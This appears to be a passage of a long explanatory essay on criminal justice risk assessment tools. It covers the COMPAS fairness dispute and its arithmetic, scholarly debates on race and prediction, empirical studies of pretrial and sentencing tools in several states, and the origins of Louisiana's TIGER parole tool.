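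To test bc2, the researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. In the sample they used to check redaction, 98.2 percent of the original narratives contained something the law says to remove, and only 3.3 percent did after bc2 processed them. They also found a gap in the law, which lets prosecutors see where an incident happened. When bc2 also removed locations and more physical details, it eliminated 43.1 percent of the clues to race that remained after the legally required redactions.

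That is careful work, and it spares prosecutors a task that few offices could have staffed. But the researchers measured how well the program hides race, not whether prosecutors then charged fewer people or treated Black and white suspects more alike. They note that research on racial bias in charging has had mixed results, so there may be little bias at this stage for redaction to remove. Even perfect redaction would also leave in place any bias in whom police arrested before the prosecutor opened the file.

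## Can a fair risk score leave racial inequality in place?

Risk scores depend on earlier policing as much as redacted police reports do. Designers can leave race out of a formula and still build it from arrest records that differ by race. They can also test the score for fairness, but a score can pass one test and fail another. This caused a public dispute over the COMPAS risk score in 2016.

### The COMPAS dispute

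For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 or 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman ran after her. COMPAS rated her 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools, and COMPAS rated him 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

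Two cases prove little, but the totals followed the same pattern. Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* reports that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants high risk (the false positive rates). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants low risk.

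In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Northpointe found that about 60 percent of defendants labeled high-risk were arrested again within two years, whether they were Black or white. Because this share, called the label's predictive value, was the same for both races, a judge could read the label the same way for any defendant.

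### Why both sides could be right

The false positive rate depends on the base rate, which here means the share of a group that has a new arrest. Call the base rate p, the predictive value PPV, and the miss rate FNR (the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag). Correct flags then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a predictive value of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. All the wrong flags fall on people with no new arrest, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate:

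FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 people, and the score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both. The base rate is 0.5 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
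| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is right 60 percent of the time in each group, so the score passes Northpointe's test. But among people who would stay out of trouble, members of Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of Group B. ProPublica found this kind of gap.

The formula also fits COMPAS. With a predictive value of 0.6 for both races, ProPublica's error rates imply a base rate of about 48 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for white defendants. That difference alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.4 times the white one. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, which multiplies the ratio by 1.4 again, to nearly 2.

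The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate team that included Jon Kleinberg proved that no score can avoid this conflict under ordinary conditions. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, notes two very rare exceptions: the groups have the same base rate, or the predictions are perfect.

### Equal shares and the same total

Officials might object that Group A gets 500 of the 800 flags and tell staff to flag the 400 highest scorers in each group instead. The total would still be 800, so if judges detain everyone flagged, the jail would be as full as before. Naomi Murakawa criticized administrative tinkering for changing neither the scale nor the racial concentration of punishment. This change would reduce the concentration but not the scale.

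Equalizing the flags does send 100 members of Group A home. But 100 members of Group B are held in their place, and if the score works, they are less likely to be arrested again than the people they replaced. Officials could instead cut Group A's flags to 300 and leave Group B's unchanged, for a total of 600. That would also reduce the number of people flagged, but the test doesn't require it, since 900 flags in each group would be just as equal.

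### Why the base rates differ

COMPAS and most other tools predict arrest, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Mayson cites national figures showing that police cleared 45.6 percent of reported violent offenses and 17.6 percent of reported property offenses by arrest in 2017. Suppose that 600 people in each of the example groups commit a new crime, and police arrest 500 of them in Group A and 300 in Group B. The base rates of arrest are 50 and 30 percent, as before. The score still passes Northpointe's test even though both groups reoffended at the same rate, because the test checks scores against arrests and can't detect errors in the arrest data.

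How much of the real gap arises this way depends on the crime. The share is large for marijuana, and apparently for drug arrests overall. Justice Department investigators found arrest disparities in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore that crime rates alone could not explain. The share is more disputed for violent crime. In 2017, the Black arrest rate for murder and robbery was about seven times the white rate. The researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp treat arrests for violence as a sound measure of offending, a view Murakawa would call racial innocence.

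Mayson takes no position on violent crime, but she wants people in the debate to say which explanation they assume, because the remedies differ. If arrest data misrepresent how often each group commits the crime, tool designers should correct the data or stop using them. If the groups do commit the crime at different rates, no change to the data will remove the gap.

### Harcourt's warning about risk and race

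The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt thinks prediction is especially dangerous when reformers use it to reduce prison populations. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he argued that risk now means little more than criminal history, and that "prior criminal history has become a proxy for race." Releasing low-risk prisoners would therefore favor white prisoners and make the remaining prison population more heavily Black.

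One of Harcourt's precedents is the move toward admitting people to mental hospitals according to risk. Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) reports his figures, which show the nonwhite share of admissions rising from 18.3 percent in 1968 to 31.7 percent in 1978. The rise coincided with that move, but the figures don't separate the effect of risk assessment from other changes in mental health care. Harcourt also points out that parole predictions between the 1930s and the 1970s used race openly. Stevenson and Cox, in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace early crime prediction to eugenics, though they accept that "tainted origins" do not automatically condemn today's tools.

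In a later article with the same title, Harcourt (2015) warned of a "ratchet effect," in which the treatment of people in high-risk categories damages their jobs, schooling and families. Mayson describes the effect as a racial disparity that compounds over time.

Suppose a state holds all 2,000 people in the example and then releases everyone without a flag. Group A's share of the people still held rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, which supports Harcourt's prediction. But the number of Group A members held falls from 1,000 to 500, which his prediction leaves out. Harcourt would prefer to cut prison admissions, which he thinks did more than long sentences to fill the prisons. If a state could cut admissions just as soon, it would have little reason to use the score. Otherwise someone has to decide whether a smaller but more unequal prison system is an improvement.

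Skeem and Lowenkamp also dispute that criminal history is a "proxy" for race, because in their study of a federal tool it helped predict arrest even after they accounted for race. Mayson replies that they use "proxy" to mean a variable with no predictive power of its own, while Harcourt uses it to mean one that correlates with race. Black defendants would still have higher scores on average under either definition.

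### Mayson's reply

Mayson doubts that dropping risk scores would help, because all prediction "functions like a mirror" held up to the past. A judge who weighs a defendant's record also carries past inequality forward, but less consistently than a score does and without a formula that anyone can inspect.

She doesn't think technical repairs solve the problem either. If the predicted event is more common in one group, removing inputs that correlate with race can't close the gap without making the predictions worse. Equalizing error rates usually requires a different cutoff for each race. A court might label white defendants high risk at a 15 percent chance of arrest, and Black defendants only at 25 percent. Two people with a 20 percent chance would then get different labels because of their race. She adds that most crime victims are the same race as the offender, so a score that understated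 risk among Black defendants would miss crimes that mostly harm Black people.

Mayson also calls it incoherent to demand equal treatment for people with the same eventual outcome, since nobody at a bail hearing knows the outcome. That is a good reason not to build equal error rates into a score, but a weaker reason to ignore them. An auditor reviewing old cases does know the outcomes, and can see which group had more people detained for crimes they would not have committed.

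The mirror argument needs another qualification. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson observes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) that an accurate procedure reproduces an existing pattern in ways that a more random one would not. A judge who detained 800 of the 2,000 people by lottery would pick about 400 from each group. Only about 320 of them would have had a new arrest, compared with 480 of the 800 people the score flags, so equalizing the groups this way would mean detaining about 160 more people who would not have been arrested again. Real judges' decisions mix chance with prejudice, so a score could widen or narrow the racial gap depending on the judges it replaces.

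Mayson's own remedy is to stop predicting events that the data can't represent fairly, and to respond to risk with support where possible.

### Two ideas of equality

Ben Green thinks the conflict between the fairness tests reveals a conflict between two ideas of equality. Formal equality requires a decision maker to treat similar people similarly, whatever made them similar or different. Substantive equality also requires the decision maker to consider the social conditions behind the differences. Green associates equal predictive value with formal equality and equal error rates with substantive equality. He concludes that formally equal decisions in an unequal society are bound to produce substantively unequal results.

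Green separates two reasons why a score might rate Black defendants as riskier. One is human bias, as when over-policing inflates their arrest rate. The other, "population inequity," is a real difference in crime that results from oppression such as segregation and badly funded schools. Northpointe explained its results by saying that groups may "happen to have different distributions of scores." He objects that the differences did not arise by chance.

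He imagines a score that predicts every case correctly to show that accuracy can't solve this. In the example, it would flag the 500 people in Group A and the 300 in Group B who will have a new arrest. It would pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's test, and it would flag as many people from each group as the flawed score did.

The perfect score also exposes a weakness in Green's scheme. He matches equal error rates with substantive equality, so a score with zero errors for everyone achieves it, yet he presents this score as an example of injustice. The mathematics proves that two statistics conflict, but not that one of them represents substantive equality, and his example counts against that claim. In his 2022 article, Green says he does not want to put substantive equality into a mathematical model. He asks instead for smaller inequalities before the decision and less harm to people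 who receive unfavorable decisions.

Green had also hoped that risk scores would make structural racism harder for courts to dismiss. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Supreme Court accepted unexplained disparities partly because it thought criminal justice needed discretion. A court that follows a standard formula can less easily use discretion as an excuse. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court ruled that judges may consult COMPAS scores at sentencing, despite ProPublica's findings. Green doubts that statistics alone will persuade judges.

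### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Some data scientists, including Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, have argued that equalizing error rates makes predictions worse, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, using the Broward County data. With methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they find racial bias in the data and more of it in the predictions of common statistical models. If they are right, prediction amplifies the inequality that Mayson says it mirrors.

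They then add fairness constraints, which force a model's predictions to meet a chosen standard of equal treatment, and find that this need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. Accuracy is usually measured against rearrest, which policing distorts. A model that predicts fewer arrests of Black defendants might fit the arrest records less well but describe the defendants' behavior better.

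This is a good reason to distrust the usual estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. But the same distortion makes it hard to prove that the adjusted model is better, since that would require a more reliable record of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that they know of no evidence that Black Americans commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. That seems too sweeping for homicide, because deaths are recorded whether or not police arrest anyone. Mayson cites data showing that gun homicide rates are higher in Black communities than in white ones, by a margin that varies by state.

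### Predicting rare violence

A score can also be equally accurate for every race and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In most places, only 2 to 5 percent of released defendants are arrested for a new violent felony before trial, and Marco Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates how this low rate affects predictions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested. Pollanen estimates that current tools flag such people about two to six times as often as everyone else. A tool that flagged 40 percent of the 30 and 10 percent of the other 970 would produce 12 correct flags and 97 wrong ones, so about one flag in nine would be right. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag the 30 at about 32 times the rate of the others.

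One objection is that judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so the rate among people they release underestimates the rate among all defendants. Pollanen calculates that even if the true rate were 6 percent instead of 3, a tool would need a ratio of about 16.

He also argues that over-policing makes flags less reliable. In his illustration, two groups have the same 3 percent rate of violence, and a tool counts ten risk markers of the kind found in criminal records. Among people who won't be violent, each marker appears in the records of 15 percent of the less-policed group and 35 percent of the more-policed group. With the same cutoff for both groups, 64 percent of the people flagged in the less-policed group turn out to be violent, compared with 11 percent in the more-policed group.

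Those numbers come from assumptions, and the COMPAS data don't show such a gap. About 20 percent of both Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk for violence had a new violent arrest. But Black defendants had a higher recorded base rate, which raises predictive value and could hide the effect Pollanen describes.

Pollanen recommends that courts not justify detention with a violence label that is right less than 20 percent of the time. Courts would then detain fewer people because of a score, a change that none of the fairness tests requires. He worries that officials will instead collect more invasive data about defendants to improve the predictions, which he opposes.

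## Have risk assessment tools reduced detention or racial disparity?

Many courts have now used risk scores long enough for researchers to test what supporters promised. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya, 2024) cites an advocacy group's estimate that 60 percent of Americans live in a jurisdiction with a pretrial risk tool. Studies have usually found that judges who saw a score became slightly more lenient, and in several places the change wore off. Jail populations fell much further in a few places that adopted a tool, but those places also changed their laws, policing or both, and some of the decline happened before they adopted the tool.

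### Randomized trials in Utah and Wisconsin

The largest randomized trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties. It randomized whether the judge would see a defendant's PSA. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report figures for 9,855 first arrests.

Utah judges make their first decision about release without a hearing, and nobody speaks for the defendant. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they choose to look up. They can release the person without cash bail, set a low or high bail, or order detention. The researchers knew what the tool recommended in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. The rates below are calculated from their figures.

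| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Released without cash bail, when the tool recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Released without cash bail, when the tool did not | 15% | 16% |
| New arrest or citation within two years | 16% | 17% |

Seeing the score made judges more lenient. They released about one more defendant without bail for every 19, and this difference of 5.3 percentage points is too large to be chance in a trial of this size. Nearly all of it comes from cases in which the tool recommended release. New arrests were slightly more common among defendants whose judge saw the PSA, but chance could easily explain this.

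Even so, judges who saw a recommendation to release rejected it 72 percent of the time. The tool recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants, more than three times the share that judges released without bail when they didn't have the tool. The figures also measure decisions rather than time in jail, and a defendant whose judge set no bail may stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold.

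The PSA trial discussed earlier, in which the tool had little effect, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it covered 1,891 cases and that decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70 percent of the time when the judge saw it. Judges could have made the same decisions without the recommendation, so the match rate doesn't measure the tool's influence. Error rates were about the same with and without the score.

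Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that the Dane County trial can show what a full rollout would do. Only one judge took part, and that judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. To stay consistent, the judge may have ignored the score throughout or applied its logic to the odd-numbered cases too. Either habit would hide an effect that might appear if every case came with a score. Raji and Liu also model a judge who stops responding after too many high-risk warnings, or after seeing the tool make mistakes. They don't have evidence that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways, but the objection is fair. A better trial would randomize judges as well as cases, so that some judges always saw a score and others never did.

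Utah judges also saw a mixture of scored and unscored cases, so the effect of scoring every defendant there could be larger than 5 points. But the effect could shrink as the tool becomes routine.

### Effects that wear off

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that started using a risk tool overnight. Defendants who came in just before and just after the change were probably similar, so a sudden jump in releases would point to the tool. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, which would mean a drop from 40 of every 100 defendants to about 37. The use of bonds that require no money rose by 6.5 percent. Neither change lasted more than two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though nonviolent crime may have.

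This design is most reliable in the first few weeks. As time passes, other causes can increasingly influence the results, so it is less certain that the effect disappeared than that it occurred. But the same kind of effect has also disappeared elsewhere over longer periods.

Kentucky's House Bill 463, passed in 2011, required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, analyzed more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges' bail decisions changed considerably once the law took effect, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only a little, and judges then drifted back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased. Because the law introduced the score requirement and the new default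 together, these results don't isolate the effect of the score. Even the combination did not produce a large or lasting change in releases while judges could override the default. The state later began releasing some low-risk defendants without waiting for a judge.

Judges may return to their earlier habits because they fear blame for a release that goes wrong. In a later study of Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, apparently because it gave them some protection from blame. If the tools work this way, their influence depends on whether the public accepts the recommendation as an excuse, and it may fade after a few well-publicized failures. This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies directly tests why the effects faded.

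Sentencing tools have a similar record. Virginia introduced one in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but they could not detect a reduction in reoffending. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. However, judges often departed from the advice, and the tool's influence declined over time. They were especially lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as risky because young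 people reoffend more often. Many judges consider young people less blameworthy, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure.

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, in use since 2020, seems to have had even less influence. In *Ghosting the Machine*, the interview study discussed earlier, judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless." Years of public opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to weaken the tool until it did little more than suggest when a judge might want more information about a defendant. Judges also did not reliably receive information about the scores. Opponents feared that the tool would lengthen sentences, and their opposition may have helped make it too weak to either lengthen or shorten them.

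Combining studies does not resolve the question. The pooled analysis mentioned earlier, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* by Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), covers 22 studies completed by August 2017, with data on more than 1.4 million adults and adolescents. The odds of incarceration with a tool in use were 0.63 times the odds without one. If half of a group would have gone to jail or prison without a tool, about 39 percent would go with one.

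Viljoen and colleagues call that difference small, though it isn't trivial. But it stopped being statistically significant when they removed the studies with a high risk of bias, and they rate the strength of the evidence as low. The pooled studies also cover bail, sentencing and release from custody, and a score may matter more in some of these decisions than in others. For Kentucky, they used Stevenson's analysis instead of a 2014 report from the Arnold foundation because Stevenson's was more comprehensive.

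### New Orleans and Lucas County

Some places that use a risk tool have cut their jail populations by much more than any of these studies would predict. *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety* (Butcher, Cissner and Jensen, 2026) examines two of them, New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio. Both belong to the Safety and Justice Challenge, the MacArthur Foundation's program to reduce the use of jail. Lucas County adopted the PSA in 2015, and its average daily jail population has since dropped by more than 45 percent. New Orleans adopted it in 2018. Its jail population is 17 percent lower than when the program began, though it has been rising since mid-2021.

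The PSA was one of many reforms in New Orleans and Lucas County. Both places diverted some people with mental illness or addiction away from jail, and New Orleans gave more defendants a lawyer at their first hearing. Lucas County staff looked for people in jail whose cases they could settle quickly. The county also had to reduce jail crowding whether or not it used the PSA, because a federal consent decree had covered its jail since 1976 and a judge ordered a new plan in 2015.

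The PSA is also an unlikely explanation for the 37 percent fall in bookings into the Lucas County jail between 2015 and 2022, because judges generally use it to decide about people whom police have already booked. Police decisions and the pandemic are better explanations. Butcher and colleagues left 2020 out of their samples, but their final year in New Orleans is 2021, when arrests had not fully recovered. The share of bookings there that ended in a bail bond fell from 39 percent in 2017 to 32 percent in 2019, then rose to 61 percent in 2021. Butcher and colleagues see the later rise as a sign that fewer people stayed in jail. It also means that the city was relying more on money bail three years after adopting a tool meant to replace money bail.

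*Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), published by the Center for Justice Innovation, emphasizes public safety. The share of people with a new felony arrest fell from 23 to 6 percent in New Orleans and from 18 to 13 percent in Lucas County, in samples matched on race, age, gender and prior felony bookings. These declines make it hard to argue that the reforms caused a wave of crime, but they don't establish that the reforms prevented any, because police who make fewer arrests will record fewer rearrests whatever the courts do.

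### New Jersey

New Jersey is the best-known case, and it changed nearly all of its pretrial system at once. According to Rabner (2020), the state's chief justice, a jail study prompted the reform. It found that 38.5 percent of the people in jail in 2012 were there only because they could not meet their bail terms. Before the reform, a judge who thought someone was dangerous usually had no power to order detention, and instead set a bail the person couldn't pay. Voters amended the state constitution to allow detention without bail, and the amendment and the new law took effect together on January 1, 2017.

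*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) describes other changes that began on the same day as the PSA and the decision framework. Judges almost stopped using money bail as an initial condition of release, setting it only three times in 2017. Jailed defendants had to see a judge within 48 hours, and the average wait for a first hearing fell from 5.7 days to 1.2. Public defenders agreed to represent everyone at that hearing, prosecutors faced deadlines for bringing charges and finishing cases, and the courts set up a monitoring program.

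Anderson and colleagues, who work for the research organization MDRC, used monthly records from January 2009 to June 2016 to project what would have happened in 2017 without the reform. Arnold Ventures, which sponsors the PSA, paid for the study. In July 2017 there were 15,264 arrests, 12.5 percent below the projection. Nearly all of the shortfall was in minor offenses such as loitering. About as many people entered jail as projected, but they left sooner. Of the people arrested that month, 1,150 spent ten days or more in jail, 36 percent fewer than the projected 1,804.

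These effects are large, and the projection fits the earlier years well enough to make them believable, but they are effects of the whole package of reforms. Ending money bail and holding hearings within two days would shorten jail stays even without a risk score. The PSA may have encouraged police to send more people home with a summons, but officers could always issue one without a score. Newark's police were also cutting back on stop-and-frisk after the Justice Department took action against them, which could have reduced arrests, but the decline looked much the same when Anderson and colleagues left out Newark's county.

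New Jersey's pretrial jail population began to fall before the law took effect. Filter's *Working as Intended* reports that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 43.9 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, and attributes part of the drop to more frequent use of summonses. The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* gives the counts as about 8,900 and about 5,000. By the last day of 2016, before any judge had to use the PSA, the number had already fallen to about 7,200. It fell by another 20 percent in the law's first year, as News 12 New York's *Courts* (2018) reported. The reform may still have caused some of the early decline. A few counties tried out parts of it in the second half of 2016 while judges and staff around the state were training for it, and Anderson and colleagues found that minor arrests also started to drop in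 those months.

Much of the drop in New Jersey's pretrial population did not last. Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform* puts the reduction between 2015 and 2022 at 20 percent, which would return the population to roughly its level just before the law took effect. The New Jersey Judiciary's *NJ Judiciary Releases 2021 Annual Criminal Justice Reform Report* (2022) attributes the rebound to the pandemic, which made cases take much longer to finish. Someone whom a judge detains without bail usually stays in jail until the case ends, so delays quickly fill the jails, and risk scores can do little to prevent that.

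The makeup of the jail population changed more durably. The share of people held in the county jails because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less fell from 12 percent in 2012 to 0.2 percent by October 2020, and the New Jersey Judiciary says it has stayed low. This is the reform's clearest achievement, and it resulted from the end of money bail.

Three months into the reform, the New Jersey Attorney General (2017) passed on complaints from police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify both the PSA and the framework. The state's highest court soon approved new rules for the framework, listed in the New Jersey Judiciary's *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*. Thirteen weapons offenses now led to an automatic recommendation against release, and eight others to stricter monitoring. The same change introduced the rule against release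 for people with two unresolved cases.

The attorney general also changed his own instructions. Police could at first seek a warrant when either PSA score was 4 or higher, but from May 2017 the threshold was 3. The State of New Jersey announced that prosecutors would be expected to ask for detention in serious gun cases. The PSA formula did not change, but the same defendant was now more likely to spend a night in jail.

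In June 2022 the legislature wrote the gun rule into law. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive from the head of the state's court administration, explains how it works. Court staff must recommend against release for certain gun crimes, such as possessing an assault firearm, or burglary when the defendant also faces a firearm charge. If the prosecutor asks for detention and the judge finds probable cause, the judge may treat the staff's recommendation as enough evidence to overcome the usual presumption of release. The judge doesn't have to detain the defendant, and the prosecutor must still show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be adequate.

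Grant adds that no other recommendation against release can serve as evidence in this way. Suppose one defendant has the highest possible scores, and another has the lowest but is charged with possessing an assault firearm. The framework recommends against releasing either of them, but only the second recommendation can count as evidence for detention, and it does not depend on the defendant's score. On this point New Jersey law now gives more weight to the charge than to the prediction, although prediction was supposed to correct judges' tendency to overrate the current charge, among other mistakes.

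New Jersey judges now grant about half of detention motions. The New Jersey Judiciary counted 15,925 motions for people arrested in 2024, of which judges granted 7,832 and denied 4,776. Prosecutors withdrew or judges dismissed most of the rest. The proportions were almost identical in the first half of 2025. These figures are for motions rather than people, since one defendant can face several.

New Jersey's racial figures partly support what Naomi Murakawa would predict. According to the state's 2018 report, Black people made up 54 percent of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018, though about 3,000 fewer Black residents were in jail in 2018. Bernard Harcourt's prediction of a more heavily Black jail population did not come true. These figures don't show whether the reform changed how courts treat comparable defendants. MDRC's *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity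 (NJ CARE) Study* is designed to answer that question and starts from the premise that little rigorous evidence exists.

### Race in the federal courts

The most encouraging numbers on race come from the federal system. Before a federal judge decides whether to release a defendant, a pretrial officer recommends release or detention, and judges agree 87 percent of the time. Since 2009 officers have had a tool called the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). Christopher Lowenkamp and colleagues analyzed 653,643 cases involving Black and white defendants from October 2004 to March 2024. Lowenkamp helped develop the PTRA and works for the office that administers the federal courts.

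At the start of the period, officers were 68 percent more likely to recommend detention for a Black defendant than for a white one, and by the end they were 17 percent more likely. The study reports this fall from 68 to 17 percent as a 75 percent drop in disparity. The ratio of the Black to the white recommendation rate fell by about 30 percent, from 1.68 to 1.17.

The timing suggests that the tool may have helped. The ratio was rising slightly until October 2011, when officers first completed more than half of the assessments before the defendant's hearing. It then dropped by 0.08 and kept falling by roughly 0.005 a month. The trend did not change again in July 2014, when the assessments began to count toward officers' official workload. The 2011 drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the overall detention rate and the mix of charges. They warn against concluding that the PTRA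 caused it, because every district adopted the tool, which left no comparison group.

Their caution is justified, because racial gaps were narrowing even in places the PTRA doesn't reach. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite research showing that Black Americans were 8.2 times as likely as white Americans to be in state prison in 2000 and 4.9 times as likely in 2020. Congress also reduced the difference between crack and powder cocaine penalties in August 2010, a year before the drop. October 2011 is too early a date for full adoption. *The Federal Pretrial RAT*, a page on an advocacy site, reports that as late as 2014 officers completed only about half of the assessments before the judge's decision, and about three-quarters by 2018. If the tool were driving the improvement, the gap should have closed faster as officers completed more assessments in time, but after 2014 it closed more slowly, if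 anything.

The ratio of Black to white detention rates can also fall without any drop in detention. Suppose officers recommend detention for 50 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants, a ratio of 1.67. If they later recommend it for 70 and 60, the ratio is 1.17. By this measure the disparity has fallen by three-quarters, yet more people of both races are in jail. Something like this may have happened in the federal courts, where the detention rate has climbed for decades and now exceeds two-thirds. That rate includes Hispanic defendants, whom the study left out, so it may exaggerate the increase among the people studied. But by Murakawa's measures, the federal system became less racially concentrated as it grew harsher.

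The same research group simulated a policy of releasing defendants according to their PTRA scores, which would cut detention by 39 percent for Black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. Courts have not used the scores that way, and detention has risen in the more than fifteen years that officers and judges have had the tool.

Scores based on criminal history are also limited in how much they could narrow the gap. Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp (2023), in *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform*, studied 149,815 federal defendants and found officers 34 percent more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants. The gap was widest in ambiguous cases, including those of people with little or no record, where officers had the most discretion and a tool could plausibly help. But up to 79 percent of the gap came from official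 policies, such as the emphasis on criminal history, and a tool that scores criminal history reproduces that part.

### Race and the power to override

Research on other tools generally finds that they don't widen racial gaps. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 21 studies, which concluded that the tools "can contribute to reductions in disparities." Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same review less favorably, as finding little evidence of harm and few studies good enough to settle the question.

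Where racial gaps have widened, judges' overrides seem to be the main reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied Kentucky judges' first bail decisions under House Bill 463. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default of release without money bail more often than those in counties with more Black residents. The same judge was also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant. In Virginia, judges' departures from the sentencing tool's advice also tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

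Stevenson, by contrast, found that Kentucky's law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Albright measured the conditions that judges set at the start of a case, while Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. Defendants can post bail or get a second decision in between. Adjusting for regional trends may also remove some of the difference between counties that Albright counts as part of the law's effect. A Black defendant in a county where judges ignored the default was still worse off than a white defendant in a county where they followed it, even if each judge treated all defendants alike.

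## Can a tool built for reform be turned to harsher punishment?

Judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Utah could ignore the scores they saw, and often did. A 2024 Louisiana law took that freedom away from the state's parole board. The board can no longer parole prisoners under the ordinary rules if a computer program rates them above low risk, however well they have done in prison. The program, called TIGER, began as part of an effort to reduce prison populations. ProPublica, which investigated the law with the New Orleans outlet Verite News, consulted seven criminal justice experts, who said no other state uses risk scores to automatically deny parole to large numbers of prisoners.

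### From treatment to parole

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states hold fewer prisoners. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them the most help, such as addiction counseling, therapy and job training. "The whole purpose of this was to slow down the revolving door," says Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create the tool. He says it was never meant to keep people in prison.

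TIGER played a part in parole decisions well before 2024, though, and its makers approved. According to *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an admiring article from LSU, Nordyke helped to win parole in 2016 for Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence at 15. The case for release included a low-risk TIGER score calculated for the hearing. Students in LSU's parole clinic later used scores in the same way. The state adopted TIGER in 2018 to replace a 13-question checklist that rated most prisoners medium risk. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist and TIGER's other creator, thought the checklist had kept harmless people in prison because it gave the board no way to pick them out. TIGER placed most prisoners at the low end of the scale.

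LSU credited the tool with helping to cut the state's prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to under 27,000 in 2021. That is generous, because the legislature had passed laws in 2017 to reduce the number of nonviolent prisoners. More than half of the drop also came in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced admissions, according to monthly counts in the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Briefing Book* (2026).

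### What the score counts

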